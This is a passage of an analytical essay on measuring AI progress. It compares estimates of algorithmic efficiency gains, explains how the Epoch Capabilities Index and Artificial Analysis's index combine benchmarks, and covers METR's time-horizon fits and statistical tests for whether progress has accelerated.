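Scores on different benchmarks rise together, even on tests of very different skills. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) gives two explanations, and the correlation alone cannot show which is right. Models may have a general ability that improves all their scores, or companies may buy training data for every important field, so that separate improvements arrive at the same time. Those who think the gains are mostly real argue that other scores should lag behind if developers were preparing only for a few famous tests, but buying data for every field could also prevent that lag.

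Tasks that developers could not have prepared for are more informative. Epoch AI keeps a set of puzzles from a game it has not named. Models have improved at these puzzles, although developers are unlikely to have trained models on that game. In MirrorCode, models have to rebuild large programs from scratch, and they do nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. Memorised solutions should help much less in rare languages, because far less code exists in them.

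These results show that models can do more than repeat what they have practised, but practice may still have general benefits, since a model that has learned to plan and check code in Python can use the same skills in another language. Epoch AI is also unsure how well training carries over to tasks whose results are hard to check. When it tested learning from experience, models played a complex board game fairly well at first but improved little, if at all, with repeated play.

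### How much preparation can explain

On MMLU and GSM8K between 2023 and mid-2024, preparation for the test explains most, and perhaps all, of newer models' lead over older models that used the same compute. This lead is only part of the total rise in scores, because frontier models also used much more compute, and accuracy rose with compute even when models were equally prepared.

The breakdown by Mertens and colleagues gives a rough range for how much of the gain on MMLU-Pro came from preparation. From Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, log-odds rose by 2.5, of which shared efficiency contributed 0.7 and differences between developers 0.3. Preparation explains about 5% of the rise if it was responsible for 19% of the shared part, and would explain 40% even if it was responsible for all of both parts. The true share is probably much closer to 5%, unless the effect on this test was much larger than the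 one measured with the practice questions, or the larger models were also better prepared in ways that the regression attributes to compute.

Developers can also gain only once from teaching models the format of a test. The newer models in the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues already had most of that gain by mid-2024, so it can explain little of the later rise from 50% to 95% on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning training gives models much more practice on test-like problems, and it also helps them on other tasks. But nobody has given older and newer frontier models the same amount of reasoning training to see how much of the newer models' lead would remain.

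## Why estimates disagree: new high scores and cheaper old ones

In Mertens and colleagues' data, training compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. In the same data, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold in about a year and a half, or more than tenfold a year, so better methods and data must have had a large effect too. These findings are compatible because the first is about new records, which developers set with far more compute than before. The second is about catch-up progress, the fall in the training compute needed to reach a level that others have already reached.

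Suppose that the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states, while better software (methods and data together) cuts the compute needed for any given score to a third. After a year, a developer can match the old record with a third of the compute, entirely because of software. The new record comes from 15 times as much effective compute, a factor of 5 from larger training runs and 3 from software. On a logarithmic scale, compute contributed ln 5/ln 15, or 59%, and software 41%. Two researchers who agree on all these facts can therefore reach different conclusions, because one who studies old scores will report fast software progress, while one who studies new records will report that compute matters more.

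The same sum turns any yearly rate into a share of progress at the frontier:

software's share = ln s / (ln s + ln c)

Here s is the yearly gain from software and c is the yearly growth in compute. If c is 5, a software gain of 2 gives a share of 30%, a gain of 10 gives 59%, and a gain of 50 gives 71%. Estimates that are very different as rates can therefore be fairly close as shares.

The conversion works only if the software advances that reduce the compute needed to reach old scores also help to set new ones, and some don't. Once a model has reached a certain level, developers can use its output to train smaller models, and competitors know that the level is within reach. Catch-up progress can therefore be faster than software progress at the frontier. It is also easier to measure, because it requires only release dates, scores and compute estimates, without estimating how old methods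 would have done with today's compute.

### Sixteenfold or sixtyfold a year

Some of the highest estimates of catch-up progress come from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. For MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each score threshold (5, 10, 15 and so on), Scher picked out the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had needed. Scher then fitted a line to these models on a graph of log compute against release date, and its slope gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that score.

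The median fall between 2023 and 2025 was 16-fold a year. A mean using weights Scher chose by judgement was about 60-fold. Both are far above Ho and colleagues' threefold estimate, which covers only pre-training and ends in 2023. Scher's figures include gains from post-training, and many of the newer models reason at length before answering.

Much of the gap between 16 and 60 comes from the line fitted for a score of 45, which shows a 30,000-fold fall a year. Without that line, the weighted mean drops to about 25-fold. Scher's best guess, after considering other evidence, is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

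### How a few models can give absurd rates

The 30,000-fold line runs through six models released within seven months. Grok 3 was the first of them to reach the level, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with roughly a tenth of the estimated compute. As Scher points out, the field did not make that much progress in a week. The line stays very steep without Grok 3, but so few models over such a short period cannot establish a yearly trend.

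Yearly rates magnify differences between models released close together. If a later model needs r times less compute and comes out m months after the earlier one, the implied yearly gain is r^(12/m). A fivefold reduction in compute implies a yearly gain of 5-fold if the models are a year apart, 25-fold if they are six months apart, and 244 million-fold if they are one month apart. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes a real example of the last case, in which GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Short intervals also magnify errors in compute estimates. An error of a factor of 2 changes the yearly rate by a factor of 1.4 if the models are two years apart, and 4,096 if they are one month apart.

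A model whose compute is underestimated is also likely to set the trend, because the method looks for the model with the least compute at each level. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave rates of about 200-fold a year, until Scher corrected a few such underestimates. Missing models affect the estimated rate too. OpenAI's o1 would have reached Grok 3's level first, plausibly with less compute, but it could not serve as the starting point because it lacked a good compute estimate.

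Scher also compared two models from Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months later and did better with about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, an 11-fold reduction, equivalent to 47-fold a year. But the newer model reasons before answering and used about seven times as many tokens on the tests. Scher estimates that running the tests cost about $38 with the newer model and $3.40 with the older one. Higher running costs therefore offset some of the reduction in training compute, though probably not all of it, because the two base models were also close in ability.

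In a 2026 survey of these estimates for Epoch AI, Anson Ho calls Scher's method the "lines on a graph" approach and the main alternative "fancy statistics". The alternative fits one formula for compute, capability and time to all the models at once, so a single odd pair has less influence, but the result depends on how good the formula is.

### Epoch AI's sixfold estimate

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* takes the statistical approach. It places models on one capability scale derived from many benchmarks, on which the first GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. It then relates a model's capability C to its training compute F:

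C = k · ln F + b

The slope k is the gain in capability when compute grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The other term, b, represents software quality. To separate the two, the researchers estimated k within three model families (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), because Meta used essentially the same methods and data throughout each family. The average k was 0.168.

Once k is known, b for every other model is C − k · ln F. Among frontier models, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same gain from compute alone would require multiplying compute by exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

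The estimates from the three families differ widely. The slope from Llama 2 (0.20) implies a fourfold gain a year, and that from Llama 3.1 (0.12) implies a 20-fold gain. A low slope raises the estimate in two ways, because compute then explains less of the observed progress and each unit of software progress is equivalent to more compute. With statistical error included, the estimates range from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. The researchers are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

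They also tried other methods on their data. When they estimated k from all models regardless of date, they attributed to compute the effects of software improvements that arrived at the same time, and found a gain of only 2.7-fold a year at the frontier. A regression that included the release date gave 20-fold. A version of the lines-on-a-graph approach gave a median of 10-fold, with individual lines ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold.

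### Why one study credits compute with half and another with 80–90%

Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year on the Rosetta Stone scale. Software accounted for 0.297 of those units, or 54%, so "sixfold a year" and "about half" are the same result in different units. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gets a similar 52% from the study's figures. It also cites an estimate that software accounts for 46% of the growth in time horizons, measured at a 50% success rate.

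The 80–90% is compute's share of a score's level, but Mertens and colleagues also attribute most of the gain to compute. Most of the gap comes from their choice of endpoints. They start with Llama 2, which was behind the frontier, and end with GPT-4.5, which was unusually large and came out 19 months later. They estimate that compute grew 5,000-fold between the two, or about 200-fold a year, when compute for the largest training runs was growing about fivefold a year. Even the lower figure of 500-fold, which fits the hardware evidence better, is about 50-fold a year.

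Their estimate of shared software progress is much closer to those of other studies. It is 7.5-fold between two periods whose midpoints are almost 20 months apart, or about 3.5-fold a year. With compute growing fivefold a year, compute accounts for 56% of progress and software for 44%. The two studies nearly agree when budgets grow at an ordinary rate.

Compute's estimated share of progress depends heavily on which models are compared, as OpenAI's models show. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, capability on the Rosetta Stone scale rose from 1.60 to 2.09, while compute grew perhaps 10- to 20-fold. With a slope of 0.168, that increase in compute accounts for 0.39 to 0.50 units, or between 80% and all of the gain. From GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, capability rose by another 0.56 units, but GPT-5 probably took less compute to train, so compute's share of that gain was zero or negative.

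The dates of the data matter for the same reason. Mertens and colleagues' data end in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models. On the Rosetta Stone scale, GPT-4.5 was already behind o1, which scored 2.28, and every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

Both studies' estimates depend on uncertain slopes. Mertens and colleagues' coefficients imply a 50-fold software gain (11-fold a year) for the larger half of the major developers' models, which would make compute's share 40%. With the twofold gain for all of those developers' models, the share would be 77%. The Rosetta Stone slope is also flattest for Llama 3.1, the family with the largest model.

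Estimates also depend on the choice of benchmark. For each of six benchmarks, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* fits a curve of score against pre-training compute that about 98% of models fall below. It then checks whether 98% of the models from the next period fall below the same curve. On MMLU-Pro, GPQA and two other reasoning tests, the share was within two percentage points of 98%, so the best score at a given compute hardly changed. On MATH Level 5, newer models rose above the old curve. A study that relies on MMLU-Pro will therefore tend to find less software progress than one that includes a lot of mathematics. But the check could miss gradual gains, because most periods last only three months, and progress of threefold a year is only 1.3-fold in that time.

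### Cheaper answers and more expensive records

Prices show the same contrast between old scores and new records. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated what it cost to run models on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025, multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged. They focused on models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. For a fixed score, the price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on the mock AIME. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified was 4.7-fold, but it was based on only 13 data points, too few to rule out a price rise.

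Falling prices can also reflect competition and cheaper hardware. To reduce the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models. Any provider can offer these, so profit margins should already be thin. Their prices fell about 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on the AIME. After allowing for a 30% yearly fall in hardware costs, Gundlach and colleagues attribute the remaining factor of about 3 to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better data and distillation.

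This estimate depends heavily on which models are included. Across all open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, the price of a fixed score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than would be expected from cheaper hardware alone. The rate also varied with the score. Among all best-value models, prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

Over the same period, the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models became larger and wrote more reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, the log-odds scores of best-value models rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 a year when cost was held constant. Gundlach and colleagues associate about half of the progress on this test with higher spending, and much less of the progress on the other two. The evidence for that estimate of half is mixed, because adjusting for cost made no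 difference among the seven models that set GPQA Diamond records. However, seven models are too few to settle the question, especially when cost and release date rise together.

### Similar rates for different things

The threefold gain in *The Price of Progress* matches the one Ho and colleagues found in pre-training. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the match is a coincidence. He adds a third estimate that looks similar, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that progress is now about fourfold a year.

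Byrnes thinks Ho and colleagues' estimate mostly reflects the transformer's growing advantage at larger scale, while Amodei's figure probably counts some gains twice. For example, a company might use 60% of its chips' capacity, then buy more chips and use only 40% because the larger system is harder to coordinate. If its engineers bring the figure back to 60%, they could claim a 1.5-fold software gain, even though the company is only as efficient as before and the growth in compute already includes the new chips.

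The price study measures inference, and Byrnes attributes most of its threefold gain to distillation. As the largest models improve, developers can use them to train small models that reach scores that once required a large model. Byrnes guesses that better learning algorithms, apart from the transformer and the switch from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's, have contributed less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year.

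Byrnes, who has never trained a language model, offers these explanations tentatively. His explanation of Amodei's figure is especially speculative because Amodei did not publish a calculation. But even if Byrnes is wrong, training and inference efficiency are different and can move in opposite directions. A developer can train a small model on much more text than usual, which takes more training compute but makes each answer cheaper. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute can give roughly a tenfold saving at inference.

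That paper still averages the two kinds of estimate, giving half the weight to the price study and half to three training estimates combined, and arrives at about 2.5-fold a year. It acknowledges that none of them measures exactly what it needs, but treats the similar rates for training and inference as agreement. If Byrnes is right, the similarity adds no support to either rate.

Mixing estimates also produces ranges that are hard to interpret. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, reports that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3- to 60-fold a year. A 1,000-fold fall would take more than six years at the low rate and about 20 months at the high one. The low figure is for pre-training loss over a decade, while the high one is Scher's weighted mean for recent catch-up. Catch-up is the right quantity here because the paper is about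 how soon others can train dangerous models cheaply. The low figure probably understates catch-up because it leaves out post-training, and one extreme line raises the high figure a lot.

Ho's best guess in the survey is tenfold a year when all training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Ho calls the evidence shoddy, and no published yearly rate fully captures post-training. Most figures for post-training are one-time gains, such as the tenfold gain from early reasoning models, and cannot be compared directly with yearly rates. The main estimates are:

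| Estimate | Held fixed | Period | Stage | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on standard texts | 2012–2023 | Pre-training | Compute needed falls about 3-fold a year | The date stands in for every unmeasured change, including growing scale |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Capability score | Up to 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 6-fold a year (1 to 50), about half of frontier gains | The slope comes from 12 Llama models |
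| MIRI | Intelligence Index score | 2023–2025 | Mostly pre-training compute, but scores include post-training | 16-fold a year (median) or 60-fold (weighted mean) | Few models per line, and noisy compute figures |
| Mertens and colleagues, old score | 15% on MMLU-Pro | 2023–2024 | Mostly pre-training | 50-fold in total | Leaves out the larger model behind the final one |
| Mertens and colleagues, records | Nothing, since it compares the best models | 2022–2025 | Mostly pre-training | Compute explains 80–90% of performance | Depends on the endpoints and a guess about GPT-4.5 |
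| Gundlach and colleagues, prices | Benchmark score | 2024–2025 | Inference | Price falls 5- to 10-fold a year, about 3-fold from algorithms | Depends on selecting best-value models |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | Capability in general | Recent years | All training | 10-fold a year (2 to 50) | A judgement, with little data on post-training |

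## Joining many benchmarks into one measure of progress

Estimates based on different tests are hard to compare, and no single test can replace them all, because benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. FrontierMath's hardest level, Tier 4, saturated faster. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page lists a score of 32% for that model, released in December 2025. Nine months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported 98% for the new model. Hard tests are also useless for comparing old models. GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much better.

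The estimate of sixfold software progress a year uses a capability scale that gets around this by joining many short-lived benchmarks. The scale comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind that Google DeepMind funded.

### Placing models and tests on one scale

Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is:

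score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. It is steep when the questions are about equally hard, because models then go from failing most to solving most over a short range of capability.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty (D) of 2 and a slope (α) of 4. The first GPT-4 has a capability (C) of 1.60, so α(C − D) is 4 × (−0.40) = −1.6, and its predicted score is about 17%. GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, so α(C − D) is 4 × 0.65 = 2.6, and its predicted score is about 93%. The quantity α(C − D) is the log-odds of the predicted score, so each extra unit of capability raises the log-odds by α.

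The formula comes from item response theory, which educational researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams.

### How overlapping tests fix the scale

Suppose that the invented benchmark is becoming too easy and someone publishes a harder one. Two models take both tests:

| Model | Capability | Older test | Newer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 17% | not tested |
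| First linking model | 2.30 | 77% | 10% |
| Second linking model | 2.65 | 93% | 31% |
| Newest model | to be found | not tested | 80% |

On the newer test, the two linking models have log-odds of −2.2 and −0.8. These differ by 1.4 and the models' capabilities differ by 0.35, so the test's slope is 1.4/0.35 = 4. The test's difficulty is the capability at which the log-odds are zero. That is 0.8/4 = 0.2 above the second model's capability, or 2.85. The newest model's score of 80% corresponds to log-odds of 1.4, so its capability is 2.85 + 1.4/4 = 3.20. This puts the newest model on the same scale as GPT-4, although the two have no test in common.

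The real calculation estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, by minimising the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. The original data had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. The calculation does not use release dates or training compute, so the steady rise in capability that the researchers found is not built into the method.

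Models tested on two benchmarks are most useful for linking them if they score in the middle range on both. In the data behind Epoch AI's chart of three mathematics benchmarks, only five models have scores on both GSM8K and the mock AIME. All five score at least 82% on GSM8K and at most 7% on the mock AIME. These scores show that the mock AIME is harder, but they are poor evidence of how much harder, so the two tests have to be linked through other benchmarks.

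Overlap fixes the relative positions of models and tests, but not the numbers on the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, because only the difference C − D matters. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves them unchanged. One benchmark therefore has to serve as an anchor so that scores calculated from different data can be compared. The researchers chose WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, and gave it a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

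### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the same formula for its regularly updated Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* page lists 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models released since 2023. Before fitting the formula, Epoch AI corrects for guessing and for known errors in the tests. For example, 43% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath's easier levels were faulty, so a raw score of 57% counts as full marks. If a model has several reasoning settings, the index uses its best score on each benchmark.

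Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. These are some of the models that set records, from Epoch AI's data of September 2026:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | anchor |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | anchor |
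| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

By December 2026, the best score was 173, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page.

The index has been fairly stable. On the original scale, the two anchor models were 0.84 units apart, so one unit equals about 24 ECI points. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* lists 15 other models, and their converted scores are within 2.5 points of their September 2026 scores, even though Epoch AI had by then added many benchmarks and changed the statistical method. However, the two sets of scores share much of their data. An unchanged model's score can also move. Claude Opus 4.5 had 150 points in the September data and 152 in December.

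Slopes help to explain why some benchmarks last longer than others. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Going from 20% to 80% on a benchmark with slope α takes 2 ln 4/α points, which is about 35 points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. The record has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so the best models would go from 20% to 80% in two and a half years on WeirdML and in less than one year on ARC-AGI.

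### Evidence for a single number

A single score makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks, drawn from a set of 17, ranked the models they had in common. It found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for pairs of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for pairs of different kinds.

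Part of this agreement comes from comparing very old models with very new ones. Almost any test ranks GPT-2 below Claude Opus 4.5, so benchmarks that cover many years of models correlate strongly even if they would rank models released in the same month differently. The index also had a median correlation of 0.90 with the individual benchmarks, but that is weak evidence because the index is built from those benchmarks.

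Predicting something outside the index is a better test of it. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures their time horizons. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used about 60% of the models METR had measured to fit a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, then checked the line on the rest. The R², the share of variation explained, was 0.85. Using GPQA Diamond alone instead of the index gave 0.75, and the median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models.

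This result is good evidence that combining benchmarks is better than relying on a typical single benchmark. It doesn't show that a single underlying ability produces both measures, since both also rise with release date. The same check would be less convincing today because Epoch AI now includes METR's time horizons in the index.

### Specialisation and "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for patterns in benchmark scores that a single measure of capability would miss. It uses principal component analysis, which finds weighted sums of the scores that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The first component captured about half of the variation and gave similar positive weights to many different tests, as one would expect if it measured general ability. The second was only slightly larger than one would expect from random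 data. Models scored high on it if they were good at office and computer tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models, which is why the paper calls it "Claudiness", and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

Most models lacked scores on some benchmarks, so Epoch AI estimated the missing scores based on similar models. This may have made the scores look more regular than they are.

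Specialisation also shows up as errors in the index's predictions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests guessing where a photograph was taken. The pattern was roughly the reverse for Gemini models. These differences fit common beliefs about the companies' priorities. They are also slight evidence that scores rise together because developers work on every important skill separately, since Anthropic's work on coding did not make its models exceptional at mathematics.

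Epoch AI publishes separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. To calculate them, it keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and recalculates a model's capability using only the tests in one field (Epoch AI, *Domain-specific ECI*). A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model with a general score of 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude have scored above their general level in software engineering and below it in mathematics. The gap in mathematics may be closing, as it was less than one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

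The separate scores cannot show whether AI as a whole is improving faster at programming than at mathematics. If all models began to improve faster at programming, the general fit would give programming tests steeper slopes. A given rise in results on those tests would then count as a smaller gain in capability, and the software score would keep rising at about the same pace as the general one. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to add 34 to calculate a separate score for cybersecurity.

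### Which tests count most

The ECI's weights come from its formula rather than being set by hand. One extra point of capability raises a model's expected score on a benchmark by α × p × (1 − p), where α is the benchmark's steepness and p is the model's current score as a fraction. On ARC-AGI, one extra point adds about 5 percentage points to the score of a model at 50%, but only 0.4 to that of a model at 98%. Saturated tests therefore have little influence on the leading models' ECI scores, and steep tests with a difficulty close to a model's capability have the most.

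New benchmarks are a problem for the opposite reason. If nearly all models score close to zero, small differences in their scores greatly change the estimated difficulty. Suppose a model with a capability of 2.50 scores 2% on a new test. If a second model, with a capability of 2.65, scores 4%, the test's difficulty is estimated at 3.3, but if it scores 3%, the estimate is 3.9. Frontier models improved by 0.55 units a year on the original scale, so a difference of one percentage point in one model's score changes the estimated difficulty by more than a year's progress. The researchers think their method probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

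Splitting one benchmark into two doubles its influence, even though the questions and answers are the same. The current list has separate entries for FrontierMath's easier levels and its Tier 4, and for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Fitting the formula to individual questions instead of average scores would solve this problem, but many testers publish only averages.

The index also depends on the mix of tests, and the researchers say that their original collection probably leaned towards mathematics and reasoning. Developers may also train for particular benchmarks or report only their best results. Epoch AI reduces the risk of selective reporting by running 13 of the benchmarks itself and using independent leaderboards for 32 more. It also sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the index would understate how far those models are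 behind the frontier.

The distances between models on the ECI depend on its assumption that scores follow a symmetrical S-curve. With the lopsided curve that Fogelson and colleagues derived, the models would probably rank in much the same order, but the distances between them would change. A straight line on the index therefore means steady progress only if the assumed curve is about right. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100.

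### An index with chosen weights

Artificial Analysis instead builds its Intelligence Index by giving models a fixed set of tests and taking a weighted average of the results. Version 4.3 gave agent tasks and general abilities 30% each, and coding and scientific reasoning 20% each. Version 5.0 gives four slightly different categories 25% each, according to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka.

The weights are easy to see, and two models' scores rest on the same tests. But when Artificial Analysis replaces old tests with harder ones, the scores on either side of the change are no longer comparable. Version 4.0 dropped three popular benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, and the top score fell from 73 to 50, as VentureBeat reported. Later revisions had similar effects:

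| Version | Date of the scores | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | June 2026 | 64.9 | – | – |
| 4.1 | July 2026 | 60 | 59 | – |
| 4.3 | September 2026 | – | 47 | 53 |
| 5 | late 2026 | – | – | 57 |

The best published score fell from 65 in June to 53 in September because the tests became harder, so a plot of the best score at each date would make AI appear to have become worse over the summer. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 12 points between July and September without any change to the model, and GPT-6 Astra later gained 4 points in the move to version 5.

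Models scored on two versions can link them, much as economists link price indices when the basket of goods changes. Claude Fable 5 lost about 5 points in the first revision, and GPT-5.6 Sol lost 12 in the next. Adding both losses back to GPT-6 Astra's 53 gives about 70 on the June version, so the apparent fall of 12 points becomes a rise of 5. This assumes that each revision lowers every model's score equally, which is doubtful because the revisions gave more weight to agent tasks. The stitching method also links tests through shared models, but it uses many of them and lets each test have its own difficulty and slope.

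Dropping one test from an index can also change how much progress it shows. On Artificial Analysis's separate index for coding agents, GPT-6 Astra led the older GPT-5.6 Sol by 62 to 55. It was ahead on Terminal-Bench (56% to 37%) and SWE-Atlas-QnA (62% to 54%) but behind on DeepSWE (68% to 72%). A simple average of the three scores roughly matches both totals. Without Terminal-Bench, GPT-6 Astra's lead in that average shrinks to 2 points.

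A single version of the Artificial Analysis index suits comparisons between models released in the same few months, because it scores them all on the same tests. The ECI is better suited to trends over several years, but it still needs new tests that the best models cannot pass. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026) that developers have a much clearer idea of how to raise scores than anyone has of how to create meaningful benchmarks at the frontier. The ECI's 90% interval was 3.4 points wide for GPT-5.2 and 6.4 for Claude Fable 5, which came out six months later. Some widening is natural further from the anchor at 150, but having fewer unsaturated tests would also widen the interval.

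## Has progress sped up, and what can its trend forecast?

Researchers can use a scale that covers several years to test whether AI is improving faster than it used to. Epoch AI's index is one such scale, and the time horizon is another. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks this measure, mainly on software tasks. Both scales show a speed-up around 2024, and there is some evidence of another since late 2025. How long the faster pace can last depends on what caused it.

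### How METR fits a time horizon

METR first estimates how long a human expert takes to complete each task. For each AI agent (a model together with the software it needs to act on a computer), it then fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent has a 50% chance of success. With a horizon of 4 hours and a β of 1, an agent would succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works, so an agent may finish a 4-hour task in minutes.

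The last step is to plot the logarithm of the horizon against release date. The slope gives the doubling time. From 2019 to early 2025, horizons doubled about every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year. METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports a doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. METR's analysis treats each human time as exactly known, although some come from only a few attempts and others are guesses. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for this uncertainty, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It would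 not change the doubling time, because if every human time is double what it should be, every horizon is doubled too, and the slope on a logarithmic graph stays the same.

Errors that grow with task length would change the trend's slope. If METR recruited faster experts for its harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the trend would understate progress. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

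METR researchers acknowledge two other weaknesses in a separate note. Scoring tasks as pass or fail discards information about partial success, and the method does not fully specify how many tokens or how much experiment compute an agent may use. AISI's results show that the token budget can change the trend as well as the horizons.

The trend also describes only work with checkable answers. METR's November update added tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports much weaker results on them. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks, but there is no comparable doubling time for such work.

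### Finding a break in a trend

In the data behind *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, frontier capability rose by 0.352 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.689 units a year afterwards. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, these rates are about 8 and 16 points a year.

The usual way to find a break like this is to fit two straight lines that meet at some date, choose the date that gives the smallest errors, and compare the result with a single straight line. The bent line always fits at least as well, because it can reproduce the straight one, so it should win only if it fits much better. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a standard criterion for one of its curves:

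BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

Here n is the number of data points, RSS is the sum of the squared errors, and k is the number of quantities the fit can adjust. The curve with the lower BIC is the better choice. A bend adds two adjustable quantities, the date and the second slope. With 20 models, these add 2 ln 20, or 6.0, to the BIC, so the bent line has the lower BIC only if it reduces the sum of the squared errors by at least 26%.

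The Rosetta Stone paper tested its own method on simulated data, and the method reported an acceleration in 38% of the cases where the true trend was steady. Much of this probably comes from searching for the date that best fits a bend in the trend. Even when progress is steady, records come at irregular intervals, and the method can place the bend where they happen to cluster. If a method checked nine or ten dates, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, it would raise at least one about 40% of the time. There are also few record-setting models, so one unusually strong release near the end can tilt the line fitted after the bend.

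An alarm from this method is therefore fairly weak evidence of a real break. Even if the method caught every real break, an alarm would multiply the odds of one by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6. That would raise a 50% initial probability of a break to about 72%.

### Testing curves on later results
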